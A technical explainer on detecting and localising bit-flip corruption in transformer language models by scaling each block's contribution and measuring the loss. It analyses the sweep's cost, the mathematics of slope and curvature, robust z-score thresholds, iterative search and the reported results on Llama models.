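The published experiments used 256 MMLU questions, an average of four or five for each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Accuracy would have been a nearly useless measure because the damaged model already got almost every question wrong, so it could hardly fall further.

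Karamat and colleagues found that 64 questions were enough to give the damaged block the highest score at all four places they tested. Using 256 or 512 reduced the variation but didn't change which block came first. These faults were severe, so milder ones may need more questions. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many questions. Every run uses the same questions, so a hard question raises both the baseline and the scaled loss, and subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect.

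Ordinary text can replace the questions, and it needs no labels because each token is the correct answer when the model predicts it from the tokens before it. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, measured the loss this way on 1,000 texts while scaling the blocks of healthy models. Text also provides far more measurements for the same computation. A multiple-choice question of 150 tokens gives one loss value, for the answer, while a passage of the same length gives 149. These values are not independent, so the real gain is less than 149-fold, but it should still be large.

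The data should be broad, because parts of a model can matter much more for one task than for another. In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained one small language model on five tasks, then removed the 30% of its attention heads (the parallel units in each attention sublayer) that mattered most for a given task. Removing the heads most important for a question-answering task cut accuracy on that task from 90% to 58%, but accuracy on classifying the sentiment of sentences fell only from 92% to 86%. A sweep that used only sentiment data might therefore give a weak signal for damage in the heads that matter most for question answering.

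The test data can include examples the model saw during training, because the sweep compares the model only with itself. Such overlap would invalidate a comparison between different models. Data resembling the training data are preferable here, for a mathematical reason given below.

### What the sweep costs

With eight values of α and 32 blocks, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the sweep takes $8 \times 32 = 256$ passes, plus one for the baseline. A pass here means a run through the whole test set. Karamat and colleagues point out that their results would have been just as clear with only two values, either 0.6 and 1.4 or 0.7 and 1.3, which takes 64 passes. For a model of a trillion parameters with 64 to 96 blocks, two values would take 128 to 192 passes. (They give the lower figure as 132, which appears to be a slip.)

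We can estimate how long this takes using a standard approximation, which Fan and colleagues also use, that processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. We assume a model with 8 billion weights, questions of 150 tokens, and a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. The last column also assumes that the software reuses earlier results, as explained below.

| Values of α | Questions | Passes | Questions processed | Time | Time with reuse |
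|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 65,536 | 26 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 16,384 | 6.6 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 | 1.6 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

The software can save computation by reusing baseline results because scaling a block does not affect the blocks before it. When it scales block 20, blocks 1 to 19 compute the same values as in the baseline run. Block 20's own contribution is also unchanged before the multiplication, so if α applies to the block as a whole, only blocks 21 to 32 have to run again. Across all 32 positions, each run computes an average of 15.5 blocks instead of 32. The sublayer version also has to rerun the MLP of the scaled block, which adds a little computation.

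Reuse takes little memory if the sweep goes through the blocks in order, because the software then needs to keep only the vectors entering and leaving the current block. For 256 questions of 150 tokens each, with 4,096 two-byte components per vector, each set of vectors takes about 0.3 GB.

When a block's score passes the threshold, the full procedure neutralises that block and repeats the sweep, in case the first fault was masking a second. A model with one damaged block therefore needs at least two sweeps. The second sweep needs a new baseline because neutralising the block changes the loss.

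### Why a corrupted block responds differently

Karamat and colleagues reason that the test works because scaling a corrupted block up or down strengthens or weakens the corruption with it, whereas small changes to a healthy block should have only minor effects. They do not derive this, but a short calculation shows when to expect it and when not to.

Write $\delta = \alpha - 1$ for the distance from normal strength. For small $\delta$, any smooth curve is approximately a straight line plus a parabola, so the loss change is

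$$\Delta\text{Loss} \approx g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,\delta^2.$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the loss at α = 1, and $c$ is its curvature. A positive slope means strengthening the block makes the predictions worse and weakening it makes them better. A positive curvature means the loss rises more steeply the further α moves from 1 in either direction.

Training pushes the slope of a healthy block towards zero. The last step of an MLP multiplies a vector by an output matrix $W$, so scaling the MLP's contribution by α has exactly the same effect as replacing $W$ with $\alpha W$. By the chain rule,

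$$g = \sum_{j,k} W_{jk}\,\frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial W_{jk}}.$$

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If no small adjustment would lower it further, including making the whole matrix 1% larger, every derivative in the sum is zero, and so is $g$. Attention also ends with an output matrix, so the same argument applies to it in the sublayer version of the sweep. When α scales the whole block from outside, the argument doesn't cover attention exactly, because any change to the attention matrix that alters the input to later blocks also alters the input to the MLP.

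Fan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the loss is lowest when a healthy block is left near its original scale. In two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, they multiplied the weights of one block at a time by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and measured the loss on ordinary text. For most attention and MLP sublayers, the loss was lowest at a factor close to 1.

Unlike in the sweep, they first converted the models to a form that evaluates each sublayer several times, and they scaled all of a block's weights, not just its contribution. An MLP in these models multiplies by three matrices, so scaling all of them by 1.1 multiplies its output by roughly $1.1^3$, or 1.33, and scaling them by 0.9 multiplies it by about 0.73. With steps that large, the experiment can show that the best strength is near normal, but not that the slope is exactly zero.

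Even a healthy model should have small nonzero slopes, partly because of weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps shrinking the weights slightly. In its simplest form, training minimises the loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$, where $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, $g = -\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$. This slope is slightly negative, so a somewhat stronger contribution would reduce the loss itself. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) reports that the size of MLP matrices follows $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each training step). Quadrupling the weight decay would thus halve the size of the matrices, regardless of what size best fits the data. The paper also reports that varying the MLP's scale relative to the rest of the model made performance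 worse, and that adding a trainable multiplier to each MLP matrix removed the problem.

A mismatch between the test data and the training data probably matters more. Training flattens the slope for the training loss, not for the loss on exam questions. In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) strengthened selected attention heads in three healthy models that reason about images, by factors such as 1.16 and 1.30. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points over five benchmarks, so normal strength was not the best setting for those tasks. But in one of the models, strengthening only the heads that the method associates with reasoning lowered a mathematics score from 33.5% to 29.6%. Factors of 1.16 and 1.30 are well within the range of the sweep, although Lu and colleagues scaled selected heads rather than whole blocks.

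The operator may be able to avoid both problems by testing the model on text that it generated before the damage. On text sampled from the healthy model, no other model can achieve a lower expected cross-entropy loss, so every slope of the healthy model is zero on that text, however it was trained. *Hopscotch* similarly trains its multipliers on answers that the original model generated. The damaged model can no longer produce such text, but logs of its old answers may survive. The slopes are exactly zero only if the software sampled each token from the model's full probability distribution, and many deployed systems sample the likelier tokens more often than that distribution specifies.

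Compression can also disturb the slopes. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) observes that compression methods commonly assume the slopes are zero, and shows on Llama 3 8B that compression errors build up until this assumption fails. One of its examples stores weights in three bits. With eight bits, the steps are more than thirty times finer, so an int8 model should stay much closer to its trained state.

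### What corruption does to the slopes

Suppose a fault changes a block's contribution from $F$ to $F + E$, where $E$ is the error. Scaling the block scales both parts. The error raised the loss, so shrinking it should usually lower the loss, and enlarging it should raise the loss further. This gives the block a positive slope. Weakening the block also removes some of its useful contribution $F$, but for a severe fault this effect should be small by comparison. The argument can fail when the error is so large that the loss has levelled off, because making the error 40% larger or smaller then barely changes the loss.

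Karamat and colleagues describe this pattern in their damaged models. Scaling the corrupted block raised the loss sharply when α was above 1 and lowered it when α was below 1. The healthy blocks showed "minimal or monotonic behavior". A monotonic response only rises or only falls as α increases, so some healthy blocks also had slopes.

Damage elsewhere in the stack can explain these slopes. A transformer normalises the residual vector before each sublayer and once more at the end, dividing it by a measure of its length. Because the normalised vector has a fixed length, a large error from block 9 reduces the share that every other block contributes. Scaling up a healthy block whose contribution favours the right answer restores part of its share and lowers the loss, so its slope is negative.

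Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this competition in healthy models by removing single attention heads. In one small model, they set a late head's output to zero and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head had mattered most. The final vector became shorter on all of those tokens, so normalisation made all the remaining contributions larger. They estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of the compensation for a missing head, and note that it works the same way in the type of normalisation Llama uses.

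For the sublayer version of the sweep, the competition leads to an exact rule. Imagine multiplying every contribution by 1.01, along with the vector $h_0$ that enters the first block. All the vectors in the model become 1% longer, normalisation cancels the difference before any sublayer sees it, and the loss does not change. The slopes must therefore add up to zero:

$$g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_L = 0,$$

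where $g_0$ is the slope for scaling $h_0$. (Real software adds a tiny constant during normalisation, which makes the rule very slightly inexact.) If damage gives block 9 a slope of 1.5, the other slopes must add up to −1.5. Spread evenly over $h_0$ and the other 31 blocks of a 32-block model, that is only −0.05 each, but nothing guarantees an even spread. A healthy block could end up with a large negative slope, and a score that ignores signs would count it as suspicious.

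### Two blocks with the same score

A healthy block can also score highly with a slope of zero. The following table uses invented numbers for two blocks. The healthy block has a slope of 0 and a curvature of 10, which means the model depends heavily on it and any change in its strength increases the loss. The corrupted block has a slope of 1.5 and a curvature of 2.

| α | Loss change, healthy block | Loss change, corrupted block |
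|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.80 | −0.44 |
| 0.7 | +0.45 | −0.36 |
| 0.8 | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| 0.9 | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| 1.1 | +0.05 | +0.16 |
| 1.2 | +0.20 | +0.34 |
| 1.3 | +0.45 | +0.54 |
| 1.4 | +0.80 | +0.76 |
| **BSS** | **3.00** | **3.00** |

The two columns distinguish the blocks, because weakening the corrupted block improves the model while weakening the healthy one harms it. The BSS is the same for both because it discards the signs.

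The tie is not a freak of these particular numbers. For each matching pair of values, such as 0.8 and 1.2, the two absolute changes add up to

$$\big|g\delta + \tfrac12 c\delta^2\big| + \big|{-g\delta} + \tfrac12 c\delta^2\big| = 2\max\!\big(|g\delta|,\ \tfrac12|c|\delta^2\big).$$

The pair therefore measures only the slope or the curvature, whichever has the larger effect. The BSS is $2|g|$ if the slope dominates in all four pairs and $0.3|c|$ if the curvature does. If the slope dominates in a damaged block, a healthy block with no slope gets the same score when its curvature is about 6.7 times the damaged block's slope.

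Subtracting the loss at each weakened setting from the loss at the matching strengthened one separates the two effects:

$$D(\ell) = \sum_{\delta}\big[\text{Loss}(\ell, 1+\delta) - \text{Loss}(\ell, 1-\delta)\big], \qquad \delta = 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.4.$$

The curvature adds the same amount to both losses, so it cancels and $D = 2g$. This signed difference is 0 for the healthy block in the table and 3.0 for the corrupted one. The signed sum of the eight loss changes depends only on the curvature. It equals $0.3c$, which is 3.0 for the healthy block and 0.6 for the corrupted one. An operator who has run the sweep can compute both totals without running the model again. The two-value sweep, with only 0.6 and 1.4, also works, giving a difference of 0 for the healthy block and 1.2 for the corrupted one.

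The suspect is then the block with the largest positive difference. A large negative difference means that strengthening the block would help, as we expect for a healthy block competing with another block's error. Karamat and colleagues point out the asymmetry in their plots but did not test a score based on it, so it is only a prediction that such a score would outperform BSS on real damage.

The formula behind this prediction is less reliable for larger changes in α. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) tested the same kind of approximation on compression errors, one layer at a time. The true rise in loss was roughly ten or more times larger than the slope and curvature terms together predicted, and for five of the six layers listed, the approximation predicted a fall. The approximation may work better for the sweep, which follows a single line, than for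 compression, which shifts all of a layer's weights in different directions, but a 40% change in α is still large. The signed difference avoids some of the error because it cancels the curvature and every other effect that is the same in both directions, even if the curve is not a true parabola. If the difference between the losses at 0.9 and 1.1 has the opposite sign from the difference between those at 0.6 and 1.4, the approximation does not fit that block, and the operator should look at the whole curve.

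### Earlier uses of the same idea

Researchers used adjustable multipliers to find removable parts of neural networks long before anyone used them to look for damage. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, attached a coefficient α of the same kind to each unit of a small network. They defined a unit's relevance as the increase in error when α goes from 1 to 0. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the data for each unit, so they estimated it from the slope of the error at α = 1, which a procedure much like ordinary training can compute for all units together.

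With the usual squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to a unit's scale shrinks towards zero as the network's answers approach their targets, so important units can appear irrelevant. In one example, a unit that handled fifteen of sixteen cases received a relevance of 0.029, while a unit that handled only the one exception received 0.033. Measuring relevance with the absolute error instead gave 1.49 and 0.17, which ranked the two units correctly. The sweep relies on the flat slopes that squared error produces, because healthy parts should have a slope near zero and a departure from that value suggests damage.

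Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, brought the method to the attention heads of transformers. They gave each head $h$ a multiplier $\xi_h$ and defined its importance as

$$I_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \text{Loss}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

They removed the lowest-scoring heads first, and could take out 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in the language model BERT without noticeable harm. Later work still uses this score. For example, *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines it with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention.

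This score is poorly suited to finding corruption because it takes the absolute value of the slope for each example $x$ before averaging. Michel and colleagues do this because positive and negative slopes would otherwise cancel, and an important head could appear to do nothing. But in a trained model, the slopes should cancel. Suppose a healthy head has slopes of +2 and −2 on two examples, and a corrupted head has slopes of +3 and 0. The importance score is 2 for the healthy head and 1.5 for the corrupted one, which is the wrong order. Averaging before taking the absolute value gives 0 for the healthy head and 1.5 for the corrupted one. The sweep keeps this cancellation because it averages the loss over all the questions first.

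*Causal Head Gating* (2025) comes closer to a test for damage. It fits a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each attention head and sorts the heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere with it, and those that make no difference. A corrupted head would be an extreme case of interference, but healthy models have interfering heads too. Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder heads of their translation model one at a time. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those improved it.

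This history also suggests a much faster way to get the slopes. The slope for a block is the average product of its contribution with the gradient of the loss at that point:

$$g_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\left[F_\ell(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \text{Loss}(x)}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

One forward and one backward pass give the slope of the loss at α = 1 for every block at once, using about as much compute as three forward passes instead of 64 or 256. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) computed importance scores for all the heads of a 66-billion-parameter model this way. Those scores are absolute values, but an operator looking for damage would keep the sign. The backward pass needs more memory because the software has to store intermediate results from every block, and many programs for running compressed models do not support it. The slope at α = 1 also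 does not show how the loss behaves further away. The sweep is the practical choice on a small device that can run the model but not train it.

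## Turning the scores into a verdict

A sweep gives every block a score, and some block always has the highest score, even in a healthy model. To decide whether that block is corrupted, the operator needs to measure how far its score lies from the others and compare that distance with a threshold. Karamat and colleagues measure the distance with a robust z-score and call the threshold τ.

### The robust z-score

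The median of a set of scores is the middle one once they are in order. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the scores from that middle value. The robust z-score of block $\ell$ is

$$z(\ell) = \frac{\text{BSS}(\ell) - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as standard deviations. In normally distributed data (the bell curve), half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives one standard deviation.

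The following scores are invented. Block 6 is corrupted, and block 1 is healthy but unusually important to the model.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSS | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 3.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Distance from median | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Robust z-score | 5.4 | 0 | −1.3 | −0.7 | 0 | 35 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

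The median is 0.50 and the MAD is 0.05, so one unit of z is 0.074. At τ = 6 only block 6 counts as corrupted, but at τ = 3 the healthy first block does too.

The ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and the standard deviation, would miss the damage. The mean of these scores is 0.83 and their standard deviation is 0.86, so block 6 gets a z-score of only 2.6. A larger fault would barely raise it, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) shows that among $n$ values, no ordinary z-score can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. This limit is 2.67 for nine blocks, however high block 6 scores, and 5.48 for 32 blocks, so no block could pass a threshold of 6 in either case.

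Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, show the same failure with five measurements of a length of about 6.3, one of them mistakenly recorded as 63.1. The erroneous value has an ordinary z-score of 1.79 and a robust z-score of over 1,200.

With only a few blocks, though, a small change in one score can change the MAD a lot. If healthy block 7 had scored 0.60 instead of 0.55, the MAD would have doubled to 0.10, halving the other blocks' z-scores. Block 1 would have dropped from 5.4 to 2.7 and passed even at τ = 3, while block 6 would still have scored 17.5. The MAD is more stable in a model with dozens of blocks, but a z-score near the threshold is still less reliable than its decimal places suggest.

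### Where the threshold comes from

Karamat and colleagues derive a minimum value for τ from the risk of a false alarm in a healthy model. They assume that healthy z-scores behave like random draws whose high values are no more common than in a normal distribution, which gives

$$P\big(z(\ell) > t\big) \le e^{-t^2/2}$$

for any one block. The chance that at least one of $L$ blocks exceeds $t$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $L e^{-t^2/2}$. To keep this below a chosen false-alarm probability $p$, the threshold must satisfy

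$$\tau \ge \sqrt{2 \ln (L/p)}.$$

For 32 blocks and a 1% risk, the minimum is $\sqrt{2 \ln 3200}$, or about 4.0. It rises slowly with the number of blocks, reaching about 4.3 for 100 blocks.

In practice, Karamat and colleagues choose a τ between 6 and 8 for models with 20 to 100 blocks, which they describe as slightly above the bound. But even a small increase in τ greatly reduces the probability of a false alarm. By the same formula, τ = 6 would allow at most one false alarm in about two million healthy 32-block models, a rate about 20,000 times lower than 1%, so the formula does little to explain the threshold they use. They set τ to 6 for damaged models but to 3 for their false-alarm test on a clean one, and the lower threshold makes that test harder to pass.

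The formula also ignores the error in estimating the median and the MAD from a small number of blocks. Iglewicz and Hoaglin simulated 10,000 samples of normal data at each of three sample sizes and recorded the cut-offs that produced false alarms at set rates. They describe these rates as shares of observations, but the figures make sense only as shares of samples. Their rule flags both low and high values, but only high scores matter in a sweep, so a 2.5% rate in their simulation corresponds to roughly 1.25% here.

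| Number of scores | Simulated cut-off | Formula at p = 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.08 | 3.66 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 3.84 |
| 40 | 3.92 | 4.02 |

The formula's cut-off is about right for 40 scores but too low for smaller models. It also rises with the number of scores, whereas the simulated cut-off falls. A threshold of 6 is above all of these values, so it would be safe if healthy scores were normally distributed.

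Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a cut-off of 3.5 for picking out values to investigate, and a stricter rule for discarding data. The same distinction is useful here. If flagging a block only leads to further tests, a false alarm wastes a little time and 3.5 is reasonable. Software that automatically switches off flagged blocks needs a much higher threshold.

### Why healthy blocks can break the rule

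Most of the variation between healthy blocks is systematic, but the false-alarm calculation treats a high score in a healthy model as chance. Block 1 in the example scores 0.90 because the model depends on it, and it would score about the same in every sweep. The formula gives a chance of less than 1 in 200,000 that any of nine healthy blocks would reach a z-score of 5.4, but such blocks are common in real models. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) left the first two and last two layers out of one analysis because they were clear outliers, and *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) found the first layer of GPT-2 Small far more sensitive to compression than the middle ones.

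The false-alarm rate for a particular healthy model is likely to be close to either 0% or 100%, so averaging the results of repeated sweeps cannot remove false alarms.

#### Skewed scores

Healthy scores are also probably skewed, with many low scores and a long tail of high ones, because a BSS cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that rules designed for symmetrical data typically flag many ordinary values when the data are skewed. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a manual page from the US standards agency, notes that an outlier test may be detecting a non-normal distribution instead of outliers.

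Even modest skew makes false alarms much more likely. Suppose the logarithms of the healthy scores follow a normal distribution, with about two thirds of the blocks scoring within a factor of 1.65 of the median. Each healthy block then has about a 0.3% chance of exceeding τ = 6. In a model with 32 blocks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%, whereas the formula gives one in two million.

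One remedy is to compute the z-scores from the logarithms of the scores, which compares blocks by ratio instead of by difference. In the nine-block example, this lowers the healthy first block's z-score from 5.4 to 3.8 and the corrupted block's from 35 to 11.7. A threshold of 6 still separates them, and the healthy block is now further below it. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's example of lead levels in the blood of 33 children, a standard rule marked the highest level, 73, as an outlier, but marked nothing after they took logarithms. They also warn that a cleverly chosen transformation can hide real outliers, so the operator should decide whether to use logarithms before looking at the scores.

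The signed difference $D$, which isolates a block's slope, may suit the z-score better than the BSS does. Healthy blocks should have values of $D$ on both sides of zero, so its distribution should be less lopsided. Nobody appears to have tested this on damaged models.

#### Trends with depth

In Karamat and colleagues' experiments, faults in later blocks changed the loss less than faults in early ones. Their normalization subtracts the same number from every score and divides them all by the same number. This preserves the order of the blocks and any slope from the first to the last, so it cannot remove such trends with depth, although they write that it does. It does make scores comparable between models, since doubling every BSS leaves the z-scores unchanged.

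Suppose nine healthy blocks have scores that fall steadily from 0.9 to 0.1, and damage raises block 8 from 0.2 to 0.7. The median is now 0.6 and the MAD is 0.2. Block 8 gets a z-score of 0.3, while healthy block 1 gets 1.0. The damage is easy to see by comparing block 8 with its neighbours, which average 0.2, but the z-score doesn't use the blocks' positions.

The operator could remove a trend by fitting a line through the scores by depth and computing z-scores from the distances to that line. An ordinary fit is risky because outliers pull the line toward them. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example of a cluster of 47 stars, most of the hotter stars are brighter, but four giant stars made the ordinary line slope the other way. They recommend methods such as least trimmed squares, which fits the line to the majority of the points and leaves out the ones farthest from it. A fitted line would help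 with a steady decline, but not with a single important block at the start of the stack.

#### What the breakdown point protects

Karamat and colleagues also point out that the median and the MAD have a breakdown point of 50%. This means that extreme values in just under half of the blocks cannot push either statistic to an arbitrarily large value. The guarantee covers the two statistics, and says nothing about whether the verdict is right. Here is what happens in the nine-block example if more blocks have the corrupted score of 3.10:

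| Corrupted blocks | Median | MAD | z-score of each corrupted block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 35 |
| 6 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 35 |
| 4, 6 and 8 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 3.0 |

With four corrupted blocks out of nine, both statistics are still finite and quite small, as expected from the breakdown point. But each corrupted block has a z-score of 2.97, so it would be classified as healthy even at τ = 3. This is unlikely to matter when one or two bits are flipped in a 32-block model, but it could matter a great deal when a conversion bug damages every other block, or all of them.

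### Finding several damaged blocks

A severe fault can hide a second one. If an error in block 5 has already ruined the predictions, making an error in block 12 somewhat larger or smaller may barely change the loss. Karamat and colleagues therefore look for faults one at a time:

1. Run the sweep and compute a robust z-score for each block.
2. If the highest z-score is below τ, stop.
3. Otherwise, add that block to the list of corrupted blocks and neutralise it by setting its α to 0 for the rest of the search.
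4. Measure a new baseline loss and go back to step 1.

In the nine-block example, the first round picks block 6. If we assume for simplicity that neutralising it leaves the other scores unchanged, the highest remaining z-score is 5.4, for block 1. With τ = 6, the search stops there and correctly identifies only block 6. With τ = 3, it also neutralises block 1, one of the model's most important healthy blocks, before stopping in the third round.

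The last round never finds anything, so a search that finds $k$ blocks takes $k + 1$ sweeps. Each sweep can skip the blocks that are already neutralised, because multiplying a contribution of zero has no effect. For a 32-block model, the total number of passes through the test set, including baselines, is:

| Blocks flagged | Sweeps | Passes with eight values of α | Passes with two values |
|---|---|---|---|
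| 0 | 1 | 257 | 65 |
| 1 | 2 | 506 | 128 |
| 2 | 3 | 747 | 189 |
| 3 | 4 | 980 | 248 |

Finding two blocks takes about 76 minutes with eight values of α and about 20 minutes with two values, under the earlier speed assumptions, with 256 questions and no reuse of results. Karamat and colleagues report finding both faults this way in two test cases.

Each extra round is another chance for a false alarm, but correcting for three rounds raises the formula's minimum for 32 blocks only from 4.0 to 4.3.

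#### When the search stops too early

Searching for outliers one at a time can fail at the first step. In an example with 54 values from NIST's manual, the most extreme value has a test statistic of 3.12, just below the critical value of 3.16, so a one-at-a-time search stops and reports no outliers. If the search continues, the third value it removes has a statistic of 3.18, above that round's critical value of 3.14. The test that NIST recommends always removes a preset number of values, then finds the last one whose statistic exceeded its critical value. It counts that value and all those removed before it as outliers, which gives three in this example.

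That example uses the ordinary standard deviation, which is more vulnerable to this problem than the MAD. But the sweep can also stop early because two severe faults may each hide the other. An operator who knows that the model is damaged but finds no block above τ could borrow NIST's approach by provisionally neutralising the highest-scoring block, sweeping again, and checking whether another block now stands out. If none does, they should restore the first one. Unlike removing a number from a list, removing a block from a network changes how all the others behave.

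#### When the search removes a healthy block

A wrong choice in one round distorts the rounds that follow. The clearest evidence comes from research on pruning, which removes parts of healthy models to make them smaller. In *SLEB*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2024) chose seven blocks to remove from the language model OPT-6.7B. Ranking the blocks only once gave blocks 3 to 8 and block 10. Ranking them again after each removal gave 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, and the pruned model predicted text much better. The model could work well without any one of the neighbouring blocks, but removing nearly all of them together did much more damage. If the search wrongly neutralises a healthy block, its neighbours may therefore become more important, score higher in the next sweep, and be wrongly suspected too.

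Other blocks may also change what they do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The effect usually reached only a few later layers, so we expect only a few scores to change substantially.

Removing a block also makes the vectors passing through the model smaller. In *Prune&Comp*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that every block of two Llama models increased the average vector size, one early block by more than 70%. They argue that the shortfall left by removing a block causes damage that makes later rankings less reliable. To correct this, they multiply the vector by a constant that makes up the shortfall, then rank the blocks again. With five blocks removed from Llama 3 8B using one common ranking method, this lowered average perplexity from 513 to 16. That improvement comes from both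 the correction itself and better choices of block, so it doesn't show how much the rankings improved.

These changes are probably small after a single removal. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) compared importance rankings within each layer before and after pruning. The correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 when pruning removed 10% of the model, and 0.69 to 0.77 when it removed half. The highest and lowest ranks moved least. Removing one block of 32 takes out only 3% of the stack, but losing an important block may well be worse than losing the least important parts of every layer.

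The published procedure has no step for undoing a mistake, but the operator can spot many mistakes without extra measurements, because step 4 already measures a new baseline after each block is switched off. Switching off a severely corrupted block should lower the loss if it removes more harm than good. If the loss rises instead, the operator should restore the block and treat the verdict as doubtful.

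### Testing whether the ranking is stable

The scores also depend on which questions happen to be in the test set. To measure this, the software should save the loss for every question in every run, not only the average. For 32 blocks, eight values of α and 256 questions, that is 65,792 numbers including the baseline, or about a quarter of a megabyte.

The operator can then use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method, to check whether the verdict depends on the choice of questions. The operator draws 256 questions at random from the original 256, allowing repeats, and recalculates every score and z-score from the saved losses. Repeating this 1,000 times requires no further runs of the model. If the same block ranks first in nearly every draw and always stays well above τ, the verdict does not depend on the choice of questions. If two blocks keep alternating in first place, or the top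 block often falls below τ, the operator needs more questions.

As in the sweep, each draw must use the same questions for the baseline and scaled runs. The bootstrap slightly inflates the scores of blocks that have little effect, since the BSS counts random changes in either direction as positive. A simpler check avoids this extra noise by splitting the 256 questions into four groups of 64 and reaching a verdict from each. Groups of 64 were large enough for the faults that Karamat and colleagues tested, so all four should agree on a fault of similar severity.

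Disagreement lower in the ranking is normal, and only the stability of the top few blocks matters for the sweep. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) reports that random variation, including the order of the data, has a negligible effect on the scores of a model's most important parts but can substantially change those of minor ones. It proposes measuring how far each part's rank differs from its average rank over repeated calculations, but the printed formula lacks absolute value signs, so the deviations always add up to zero.

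Resampling cannot show how the verdict would change with a different kind of question. Hinostroza and colleagues found that the language model OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems when they removed block 14, but only about 1% on a set of programming tasks. A sweep on mathematics alone might rank that healthy block near the top in every draw. A second sweep on ordinary text would reveal this dependence. It would not show that a block needed for every task is healthy, because such a block, like the first block in the example, would score high whatever data the operator chose.

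## What the tests on Llama models show

Karamat and colleagues tested the sweep on two of Meta's language models, Llama 3.2 3B in 8-bit form and Llama 3.1 8B. In each test they flipped one bit in one block, choosing a flip that did a lot of damage. They then ran the sweep on MMLU questions and checked whether the damaged block had the highest BSS.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the model | 28 | 32 |
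| Blocks damaged, one per test | 3, 5, 9, 12 | 3, 9, 15, 28 |
| MMLU accuracy when healthy | 61% | 69% |
| MMLU accuracy after a flip | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Tests in which the damaged block ranked first | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The damaged block ranked first in all eight tests. In each test, the loss rose when α was above 1 and fell when α was below 1.

In two more tests on the smaller model, Karamat and colleagues damaged two blocks at once, 5 and 9 in one test and 12 and 5 in the other. The iterative search found both blocks each time. They also ran the sweep on an undamaged Llama 3.2 3B, and no block exceeded the threshold.

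Picking blocks at random would get all eight rankings right about once in 640 billion attempts, so luck can't explain the result. The sweep clearly responds to severe damage in these two models, but it is much less certain how often it would work for other faults and models.

There is no outside evidence on that question yet. Karamat and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 18 December 2025, and the program for IEEE HOST, a hardware security conference, lists their talk on 7 May 2026 (*HOST 2026 Program*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or an independent comparison. *RegionAlign* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the arrangement of weights in memory affects a model's vulnerability to faults, lists BitFlipScope among the possible defences but leaves testing them to future work.

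### What eight out of eight implies

If the sweep finds a fraction $p$ of all faults, the chance that it finds eight out of eight is $p^8$. The smallest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p^8 = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69.$$

This is a one-sided 95% lower bound. A method that misses three faults in ten would still get a perfect result in about 6% of such experiments. For the two-fault tests, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 22%.

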